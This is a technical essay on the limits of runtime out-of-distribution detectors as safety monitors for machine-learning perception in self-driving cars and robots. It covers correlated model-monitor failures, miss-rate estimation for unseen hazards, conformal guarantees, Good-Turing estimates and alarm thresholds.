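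Guérin and colleagues also found an easy way to improve a monitor, which is to fit it only to the training images that the model gets right. Developers usually fit it to all the training images, and this teaches it to accept inputs like the few that the model gets wrong. The change raised the share of errors that the bounding-box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections.

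The networks in this study are old and the images are tiny, so the 7% is not a reliable estimate for a current system. A better model makes fewer errors on familiar inputs, but even a perfect OOD detector will miss all the errors that remain on those inputs.

### Monitors that predict failure

Newer work evaluates monitors directly on errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mixed familiar and novel images and counted an accepted output as an error if the image was novel or the label was wrong. With an ImageNet classifier and novel images that resembled the familiar ones, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of acceptance, was 24.1% for softmax confidence and 35.6% for the energy score. A more specialised OOD score can therefore do much worse than plain confidence when errors on familiar images also count.

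A system can also use both kinds of score and accept an output only if it passes a threshold on each. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence cut the average error rate by 21% with distant novelties, but by only 6% with near ones. These gains are optimistic because the researchers used the test labels to find the best pair of thresholds at each level of acceptance.

Training can also affect novelty detection and error detection in opposite ways. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one classifier in the usual way and another on images with patches pasted in from other images. The second was better at detecting handwritten digits as novel but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes. Someone who looked only at the OOD benchmark would have preferred the second classifier.

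Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on YOLOv8's failures, labelling a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it. The monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features and those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

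The gain was large on ordinary photographs. At a 5% false alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the new monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. Three OOD detectors that used YOLOv8's features raised the figure to 65.5% at most. Their AUROC for telling unsafe images from safe ones was between 0.525 and 0.543, close to chance, while the new monitor's was 0.929.

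The new monitor had an advantage because it was trained on labelled failures, while the OOD detectors were trained only on safe images. It also performed much worse on unfamiliar images. Across six collections, including paintings, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, it raised the average share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2%, while a nearest-neighbour OOD detector reached 32.8%. The paper's conclusion reports 85% for both familiar and new domains, but its results table supports that figure only for the familiar domain. Even in the familiar domain, YOLOv8 missed about 15 of every 100 people in the images that passed.

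A detector can also be poor at identifying OOD inputs but still catch some of the model's errors. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no labelled novel examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance at finding OOD materials. Yet rejecting the inputs with the highest scores removed large prediction errors somewhat more often than rejecting inputs at random. Depending on the detector, this closed 14% to 37% of the gap between random and ideal rejection, though most unreliable predictions still passed.

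### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs and a detector misses 10% of the inputs it should flag. Multiplying the two gives the correct rate of undetected failures, 0.1% of inputs, only if the detector also misses 10% of the model's failures. If it misses 60% of them, the rate is 0.6%.

A detector that uses the model's own features will probably give the higher figure, because a feature the model lacks can cause both a wrong answer and a missed alarm. Li and colleagues found that their classifier's dog and cat features overlap, which leads it to label a dog "cat" and also keeps the dog's distance score low.

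Reliability engineers met this problem long ago in two-channel systems, where either of two separately built channels can bring the system to a safe state. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. Littlewood and Rushby call the one-in-a-million claim plainly wrong, because careful experiments have repeatedly shown that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

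An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a model and its monitor each fail on half of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of 0.0025%. But even if their failures are independent within the hard inputs, both fail on a quarter of those inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs. This is a hundred times the estimate, although neither the model nor the monitor influences the other.

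Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is attractive because it saves so much testing. By the formulas in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million. If the system has two independent channels, about 3,700 tests without a failure are enough for each.

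Littlewood and Rushby do allow a product in one special case. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a complex protection system with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired one beside it. The simple channel might contain no design faults at all. If *p_A* is the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and *p_B* is the chance that the simple channel has any fault, then

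P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The simple channel can fail only if it has a fault, and whether it has one does not vary from demand to demand. Knowing that it has a fault therefore gives no information about whether the next demand is hard for the complex channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restate both the general warning and this exception in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

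The exception does not cover an OOD detector. Even if the detector's code has no bugs, an unusual input is only an indirect sign that the model is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure that match as a reliability and cannot claim perfection for it.

### Count the misses among the model's errors

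Developers can avoid the independence assumption by measuring a different rate:

P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × P(miss, given a failure)

This equation always holds. To estimate the last term, developers run the model on labelled inputs that represent service conditions, keep the ones it gets wrong, and count how many of those the detector accepts at its service threshold. Kläs and colleagues define their in-scope detection rate in this way, although they assumed the 85 detected failures in their stop-sign example rather than measuring them. A detection rate from a benchmark of novel images cannot replace this estimate.

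The developers should then sort the errors by the model's confidence. Here is an invented result for 50,000 test images, of which the model misreads 500:

| Model's confidence | Errors | Missed by the detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 150 | 20 | 13% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| All | 500 | 300 | 60% |

Overall, 300 errors pass the detector, or 0.6% of the images. The detector adds little beyond the model's own confidence. Rejecting every output with a confidence of 0.9 or less would let through 200 errors, and adding the detector would reduce that to 190. Rejecting by confidence also discards correct answers, so the developer has to compare the two options at the same false alarm rate.

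Without the detector, 1% of images would produce an undetected failure. If the detector and the model failed independently, the detector would remove 0.9 percentage points of that. It actually removed 0.4, which is 44% of the reduction expected under independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio, which it calls "redundancy effectiveness", for groups of programs that vote on an answer.

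The errors must come from data the model did not train on. One network in the study by Guérin and colleagues misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, about 0.25%, compared with roughly 6% of test images. The few errors left in training data may also be unusual, for example because the image was labeled wrongly.

This test needs many labelled inputs when the model rarely fails. If a model fails once in 1,000 inputs and 40% of its failures are confident, developers need about 72,500 labelled inputs to collect 29 confident errors, the minimum for showing a miss rate below 10%. Developers can find errors faster by oversampling difficult conditions, but they then have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service.

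Sorting an object detector's errors by confidence is not enough, because a pedestrian it misses may have no bounding box and so no confidence score. Developers can group these misses by something that affects the harm, such as the pedestrian's distance from the car.

The result applies only to the version that the developers tested. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, saved four classifiers of small images after every tenth pass through the training data and tried three OOD detectors on each version. On one set of novel images, detection generally improved as the classifier became more accurate. But among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on that set and 20 points on images of house numbers. Developers could not have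 told from the training results which version would be easier to monitor.

### Different sensors and separately trained monitors

Defenders of runtime monitoring can reasonably reply that the monitor could be built from something other than the model's features. This kind of diversity has a good record. Littlewood and Rushby point to the Airbus flight controls, which use differently designed software and have apparently had no critical failure in very long service where that diversity was in place. They think people became too pessimistic about diversity once independence was ruled out, because channels that sometimes fail together can still be far safer than a single channel.

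It is hard to predict how much safer a second neural network makes a system. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most diverse classifiers had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two networks each fail on a share *p* of inputs and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they fail together on a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With *p* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.60, they fail together on 0.604% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

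The tasks were simple, such as recognising handwritten characters, and both networks did the same job, so the number may not hold for a model and its monitor. But Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also found correlated errors throughout their real-world data, especially between models that shared an algorithm, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks). A monitor from another supplier may therefore be less independent of the model than it looks.

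The person-detection experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues helps separate what a monitor gains by using different features from what it gains by learning about failures. The last column gives the share of people found in accepted images, at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Features it uses | Images it learned from | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% |
| ViM | YOLOv8's | Safe only | 65.5% |
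| ViM | DINO's | Safe only | 65.2% |
| Simple classifier | DINO's | Safe and unsafe | 69.1% |
| Knowledge-guided monitor | Both | Safe and unsafe | 84.5% |

Switching to a separately trained model's features made no useful difference by itself. Most of the gain came from combining both sets of features with examples of YOLOv8's failures. Replacing the angle with an ordinary learned comparison still gave 83.7%, so the choice of formula mattered little. This is one experiment with one object detector, but it suggests that a monitor needs information about the model it checks, and that separate training can't replace that information.

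A different sensor should help more, because it can pick up information that the first one never received. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated different sensors by giving networks up to five flat views of the same three-dimensional digit. The correlation fell further than with different training, but not far enough to justify multiplying the failure rates. Even with a separate sensor, a monitor's detection rate can still depend on the model. Terrosi and colleagues tested a lidar-based brake that used no machine learning, and the share of crashes it prevented fell when the driving model improved.

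Real sensors can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that it is fair to assume independent failures in some conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. The assumption no longer holds when software delays or freezes the sensor data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can shift the position of everything a sensor reports while the sensor still appears to work normally.

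Littlewood and Rushby handle such shared causes with a separate term. The rate of undetected failures is at most *M* + *F_A* × *P_B*, where *M* is the rate of failures from shared parts, *F_A* is the main channel's rate of other failures, and *P_B* is the chance that a simple monitor has a fault. Improving the monitor does not reduce *M*. A developer can estimate *M* by injecting frozen frames, delays and calibration errors into recorded drives and counting how often the model and the monitor fail on the same event.

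## Estimate the miss rate for novelties that nobody has collected

Developers can count a detector's misses on injected faults and on signs somebody has photographed. But the detection claim also covers hazards nobody has thought of, and no sample of those exists.

The miss rate would be easy to estimate from a representative sample of novel inputs. Suppose the detector may miss at most one novel input in a thousand, the stricter of the two targets calculated earlier. The calculation that gave 29 examples for a 10% miss rate gives 2,995 for 0.1%, since 0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05. A developer who tests that many representative novelties without a miss can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. If the detector misses one, the same claim requires 4,742 examples in total.

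The hard part is making the test set representative. Suppose it includes the kinds of novelty that account for 95% of those encountered in service, and the detector catches all of them. The detector might still miss everything in the other 5%, so its miss rate could be 5%, fifty times the limit.

The developer could get a representative sample by recording inputs at random in service. If one input in a thousand is novel, finding 2,995 novelties takes about 3 million recordings, and people have to pick out the novelties without relying on the detector. But about 3 million tests without a failure would show directly that the whole system fails less than once in a million. The numbers match because the sample needed is about 3/(*q* × *m*), where *q* is the share of novel inputs, *m* is the allowed miss rate, and *q* × *m* is the safety target. A detector therefore saves no testing if the developer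 samples novelties at random. To save testing, the developer has to collect novelties in a way that takes less work, which may make the sample unrepresentative.

Kläs and colleagues object that a learned out-of-scope detector performs one-class classification, meaning it must recognise a category from examples of that category alone. Developers have data from inside the tested scope, so they can measure the false alarm rate. They can also rank detectors on benchmark novelties, but they cannot measure an absolute detection rate.

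Collecting more data on familiar inputs would not help. In a hypothetical example, two countries use the same road signs, and a detector flags 5% of them as novel in both. One country then introduces signs with an unusual shape, and the detector misses 2% of them. The other changes a symbol on an existing sign, and the detector misses 65% of the changed signs. Until the new signs go up, developers in the two countries have identical data, so they cannot calculate from it which miss rate to expect.

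Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence, but they question whether to count them in a quantitative argument. A developer who counts one has to assume something about the novelties.

### What learning theory requires of the novelties

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough. In their setting, an algorithm receives *n* labelled familiar examples and no novel ones. It has to produce a rule that labels familiar inputs and rejects novel ones. If a share *q* of inputs is novel, the rule's risk is

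R = (1 − q) × R_in + q × R_out

where R_in is its average loss on familiar inputs and R_out its average loss on novel ones. The algorithm does not know which pair of familiar and novel distributions it faces, only a set of possible pairs. Detection is "learnable" for that set if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the best that its class of models allows as *n* grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

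If the set contains every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions, detection is not learnable, except for trivial model classes. In the extreme case, where familiar and novel inputs look exactly alike, the best rule is to accept everything if 10% of inputs are novel and to reject everything if 90% are. The training data are the same either way, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that partial overlap also makes detection unlearnable if the model class has rules that come arbitrarily close to zero loss on familiar inputs and other rules that do so on novel inputs.

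Even without overlap, any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be a rare familiar sign or a novelty. Fang and colleagues show that detection remains unlearnable for model classes of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, if their rules can accept infinitely many inputs. For the fully connected networks they study, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible high-definition frames has about 15 million digits, so no dataset could come close to filling the gaps.

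An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. AUROC depends on neither a threshold nor the share of novel inputs, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by leaving both unspecified.

Detection becomes possible under certain restrictions, one of which is a compatibility condition: for each possible familiar distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every novel distribution that might accompany it. This condition is necessary and sufficient when the input space is bounded and only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. Another restriction is a minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs, which suits distant novelties. Near-distribution novelties may overlap with familiar inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open the question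 of when they can be detected.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. They require only that an algorithm eventually stop with a good detector, even if nobody can say in advance how much data it will need. Several negative results become positive under this definition, but the absence of overlap is still not enough by itself to guarantee learnability.

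| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Can an algorithm eventually succeed? | Can developers fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same size limit |
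| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

The algorithm for the second row rejects every input that could be novel given the training data. Here that means it accepts only inputs within τ of a training example, so it is a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ. If the assumption holds, it misses no novelties, however few examples it has, and more data only reduce its false alarms. The miss rate of zero therefore comes entirely from the assumed gap, which a developer would have to show for signs nobody has seen.

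"Not learnable" describes the worst case, so a particular detector may still work well on the novelties that actually turn up. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. A safety case that relies on such a property should name it and give evidence for it.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Suppliers may offer a detector with a "distribution-free guarantee". This usually refers to conformal prediction, a way of setting a threshold so that the false alarm rate has a proven limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the steps. The developer scores *n* familiar inputs not used in training and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For an allowed false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 inputs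 and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score.

The guarantee requires the next familiar input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, so the false alarm rate is 5%. If the developer calibrates on daytime inputs and the car drives at night, the inputs are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

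This argument doesn't involve novel inputs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, the conformal threshold would still give a false alarm rate of 5%, but the detector would miss 95% of novelties.

Even the false alarm guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. For about 95% of sets of 999 inputs, the actual false alarm rate lies between roughly 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, provide a stricter guarantee that holds with a chosen confidence for the developer's own calibration set. They report that it sometimes reduces detection power, which means more misses.

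Newer work has the same limit. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of alarms that are false. The bound holds for outliers from any distributions because it depends on the behavior of familiar inputs.

A conformal method can limit the miss rate if the developer has examples of the event the monitor should catch. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), the hazard was a flight measurement exceeding a set limit. The researchers calibrated each of ten monitors on 50 unsafe runs and tested them on 500 trajectories, and the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. This works because future unsafe runs resemble the 50 in the calibration set. With only 50 examples, the basic method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2%, unless the alarm is always on. A guarantee of 0.1% would take 999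 examples.

### How often new kinds appear

How often new kinds of input appear is easier to estimate than how often the detector misses them. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next input is of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a fleet logs 10,000 signs and 12 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

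We can see why by removing each sign from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. The only signs that fail this check are the 12 whose kind appears once in the log. So 12 of the 10,000 signs would each have been new to somebody who had seen all the others.

In Koopman's case with 100 kinds of rare surprise, almost no kind appears exactly once in the test miles, so the estimate is close to zero. In the case with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind. The estimate is then 99%, so a developer can expect nearly every future surprise to be of a new kind.

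The result is still only an estimate of *q*. If the detector missed every new kind, an estimate of 0.12% would use up more than half of a failure budget of 0.2%. For a target of one in a million, the detector could miss at most about 1 in 1,200 of the new kinds, and the log contains no evidence on whether it meets that limit. The estimate is also uncertain because the count is only 12, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.21%.

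Software testers already use this approach. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs. If no error has appeared so far, the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it shows a new kind of behaviour, because a first error would be a new kind of behaviour. Unlike a fuzzer's operators, however, a car's developers do not control how the inputs it meets on the road are generated.

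The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to machine learning, using recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting one dataset by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With finer categories still, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. A developer could therefore get a reassuring figure just by using broad categories. A reviewer should ask for categories fine enough to separate inputs that the model might treat differently.

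Pal and colleagues calculated the published 95% by using each kind's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero. The figure is therefore not a Good-Turing estimate, although the abstract of *Blind-Spot Mass* describes it as one.

Here too developers should count encounters rather than frames. If they count frames, a sign recorded in 30 successive frames no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate falls. They also need to log encounters at random, because a log of the detector's alarms leaves out the novelties it missed.

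### Partial remedies and their assumptions

The easiest way to get novelties is to withhold whole classes from training, as in the near-distribution test. This assumes that the signs nobody has collected are like the withheld ones, which is doubtful because the withheld signs were common enough for somebody to photograph. Even if the assumption holds, the sample size is only the number of classes. Suppose a developer withholds 40 signs, one at a time, and the detector catches every example of each. At 95% confidence, the detector could still be unreliable on up to about 7% of kinds of sign (0.928^40 ≈ 0.05).

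An independent team can collect novelties that the developers did not think of. Hodge and colleagues already require independent testers to verify the model before deployment, and the same testers could examine the detector. To turn their results into a miss rate, a developer has to assume that the team finds the different kinds of novelty in the same proportions as they occur on the road. Waymo makes no such assumption about its scenario library. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and the tests are not meant to estimate an overall crash rate.

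Two separate teams can estimate how many hazards both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If each team lists 100 hazards and 60 appear on both lists, each team found 60% of the other's hazards. If the searches were independent, each team also found about 60% of all hazards, so there are about 100/0.6 = 167 in all, and about 27 are on neither list. Both teams will think of the obvious hazards first, so the number missed is probably higher.

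Expert estimates work best where engineers understand what could go wrong. An expert can reasonably judge how often a satellite-navigation check will fail at a border, because the causes of failure are known. But the same expert has little basis for estimating how often a neural network's features will reveal an object nobody has described. If the estimate must be pessimistic, as Kläs and colleagues' estimate of *q* is, the only safe value for a learned detector's miss rate may be 100%.

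If the experts can estimate *q*, developers can sometimes calculate the detection rate from unlabelled recordings. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) proves a guarantee on this rate, using one clean dataset and one that contains a known share of novelties. The calculation subtracts the expected false alarms from the total number of alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 recordings from service are novel, and a detector flags 5,850 of the recordings and 5% of clean inputs. About 4,950 alarms should come from the 99,000 familiar recordings, so the other 900 come from the 1,000 novel ones, a detection rate of 90%.

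This answers part of the one-class objection, since nobody has to identify any novelties. But small errors in the inputs can change the estimate a lot. If 2% of the recordings are novel instead of 1%, the same alarms imply a detection rate of 47.5% instead of 90%. If the false alarm rate in service is 5.1% instead of 5%, the implied detection rate falls from 90% to 80%. The method also assumes that novelties come from a fixed distribution, so the result may not hold for next year's signs.

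### Counting misses after release

Some evidence can only come from operating the system after release. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million miles of recordings. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) conclude that developers will have to release self-driving cars before they have high confidence in meeting the safety target. They would allow release if practicable testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, and the developer commits to monitoring operation and correcting the causes of near misses. They also warn against setting low standards at release on the promise that updates will fix the bugs.

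A developer who estimates the miss rate this way has to assume that misses are discovered. A missed novelty raises no alarm, so it enters the records only if something else exposes it, such as a crash, a driver's intervention or a second sensor. The count of recorded misses is therefore a lower bound. Reviewing a random sample of accepted inputs would avoid this bias, but if one accepted input in a million is a missed novelty, reviewers would have to check about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

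Public field evidence is much thinner than that. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, a Chinese outlet, July 2026) reports on a US investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas. It concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" system was engaged and sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. The investigators are also looking at a 2024 change to the system's degradation alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its sound. A miss rate cannot be calculated from these nine crashes, because the report does not establish in how many of them the system failed to recognise the degraded view, or how often the alert worked without a crash.

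Outsiders often cannot classify even a known failure. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports, so the public cannot tell whether a false alarm, a missed hazard or something else was involved. A safety case reviewer should ask for the unredacted logs and the developer's rule for what counts as a miss.

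### What a model update does to the evidence

Henriksson and colleagues' experiment showed that detection can vary widely between versions of a model with almost the same accuracy, so a result of no misses in 2,995 applies only to the version tested. A Good-Turing count from the fleet stays valid longer because it describes the road rather than the model, but it too becomes outdated when signs change or the cars move to a new region.

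Koopman and Wagner expect full-scale road tests to be too expensive to repeat for every software update. Developers can save much of that cost by replaying recorded novelties through the new version, but the recordings lose their value as evidence once developers learn from them. If the detector misses a sign and the developers add it to the training data, the sign is no longer novel, and passing the next test shows only that the fix worked for that sign. If each test's results guide the next version, a developer who releases monthly would need a fresh sample for each release, or about 36,000 representative novelties a year.

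## Set the alarm threshold and check what the system does after an alarm

Most of the miss rates above assume a false alarm rate of 5%, which is far too high for a car. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that flags 5% of familiar frames raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. To raise only one false alarm per 100 hours, it can flag only one familiar frame in 3.6 million.

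Moving the threshold that far can make a detector with an excellent benchmark score miss most novel frames. Suppose the strangeness scores of familiar and novel frames follow bell curves centred on 0 and 3.29, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.99, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of familiar frames and 95% of novel ones. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 hours requires a threshold of 5.0, at which the detector catches only about 4% of novel frames.

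Real scores may not follow bell curves that far out, so developers have to measure how much detection they lose. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports that a monitor for fleets of automated cars caught 52.9% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate and 23.4% at 1%. Even 1% is 36,000 times the rate allowed in the example.

False alarms are easy to count because ordinary driving supplies the data. About 300 hours of driving without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that they occur less than once per 100 hours on average.

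### Filtering over several frames

A common remedy is to raise the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If the detector flags 5% of familiar frames independently, a run of five occurs about once in 94 hours, which is close to the target without any change to the threshold. But the fifth frame comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 25 mph covers about 4.5 metres in that time. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the system had only about one second to start braking. The filter also makes a prompt alarm less likely. If the detector flags each frame of a novel object with a probability of 95%, it flags the first five in a row only 77% of the time.

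False alarms are likely to cluster, as the traffic-sign model's errors did. Suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. The detector then produces about 360 runs of false alarms an hour, and 41% of them last at least five frames, so the filter lets through about 150 an hour.

Published reductions in false alarms differ as widely. In *LSRE* (2025), filtering over time cut a risky-traffic monitor's false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor for 3D object detection at a threshold that caught 95% of the events it should flag. Using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

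Developers can also limit false alarms per trip instead of per frame. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a monitor that checks a learned safety condition. As long as the condition holds, the chance of any alarm during a trip is at most a limit the developers choose. Another setting makes early false alarms even rarer but can delay the detection of real problems.

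### Choosing a threshold without examples of the threat

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers can choose a threshold when they have no examples of the threat. They combined three sets of small images, two network designs and four scores (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and bounding-box) to make 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of new objects, three kinds of image degradation and three adversarial attacks. The monitor had to reject the network's wrong outputs and accept the correct ones.

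They tuned the threshold on ordinary test images alone, and on those images with added examples of the target threat, the eight other threats, or all nine. They also compared two measures of a good threshold, g-mean and F1, for a total of 1,728 results. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. F1 balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. Plain F1 had chosen a threshold that rejected every input in 116 of 864 trials, so they rebalanced the data before using F1.

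Adding examples of the target threat alone gave the best thresholds. Without such examples, using ordinary images and the g-mean worked best, and adding the eight other threats did not improve on this. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of threats spreads the scores too widely because it includes strange-looking images that the network gets right and ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong. Their statistical tests rank the methods but do not show how many extra misses a developer should expect.

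The g-mean is still a poor way to set a car's threshold, because it weights both rates equally however rare errors are. A threshold that catches 90% of errors and accepts 80% of correct outputs has a g-mean of 0.85, while one that catches 60% and accepts 99.9% has a g-mean of 0.77. Choosing by g-mean would select the first, which would reject up to 7,200 correct outputs an hour at 10 frames a second. The usual research threshold, which accepts 95% of correct outputs, caught fewer errors than the g-mean threshold in the study and would still cause far too many false alarms.

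Later work has not solved this problem. The method in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) controls the false alarm rate using only familiar data, so, like a conformal threshold, it sets no limit on misses. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that a detector's performance can depend heavily on which novel images developers use for tuning, and proposed a method that needs only the network's training data. In experiments reported in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), some detectors that keep learning in service drifted far from the false alarm rate the developer had set.

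I would start from the fallback. The developer decides how many false alarms an hour are acceptable for that fallback, sets the threshold and filter on familiar recordings to stay within that limit, and then measures the miss rate on known hazards. If the miss rate is too high, no other threshold will meet both limits, so the developer needs a better detector or a gentler fallback, such as slowing slightly at a low score and stopping only at a high one.

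### Harmless and unsafe novelties

Even a correct OOD alarm may be unnecessary, as with the robot under an unfamiliar black ceiling. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and reward to move a box to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as critical if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. Of the 500 changed episodes, 302 were not critical.

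The three detectors did well on AUROC, the usual research measure, averaging 0.89 to 0.90 at telling changed episodes from ordinary ones. Haider and colleagues then set each threshold to accept 99% of familiar data and checked whether the alarm came early enough to prevent the fall. To find the last moment when stopping the arm would still prevent it, they replayed each critical episode, freezing the arm earlier each time until the fall no longer happened.

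On average, the detectors raised the alarm in time in only 52% to 65% of the cases that needed one, and their false alarm rates were 81% to 85%. They mostly detected the change in an episode but could not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. The high false alarm rates do not mean that they flagged familiar situations as novel, because these figures come from changed episodes. The table gives results for the detector with the best average, which predicts how the arm and box will move.

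| Change | Critical episodes | Preventable by freezing the arm | Alarm in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

The heavy box shows why timing is difficult. The detectors received only positions and movements, so the extra weight did not affect their inputs until the arm touched the box.

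A monitor can instead predict harm directly. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that forecasts a vehicle's path and checks it against a formal safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. The monitor adjusts its margin of error as its forecasts prove right or wrong, and it retrains on new data to keep the margin from becoming needlessly wide. In two case studies, a small car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones, it caught most violations in good time and lost less precision than the alternatives.

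The method's probabilistic guarantee holds even when conditions change, but guarantees of this kind usually concern the error rate over a long run, and a car may have only one chance to react to a new hazard. The forecast also needs the obstacle's position. If the car's perception missed a pedestrian in reflective strips, a path through them would look safe.

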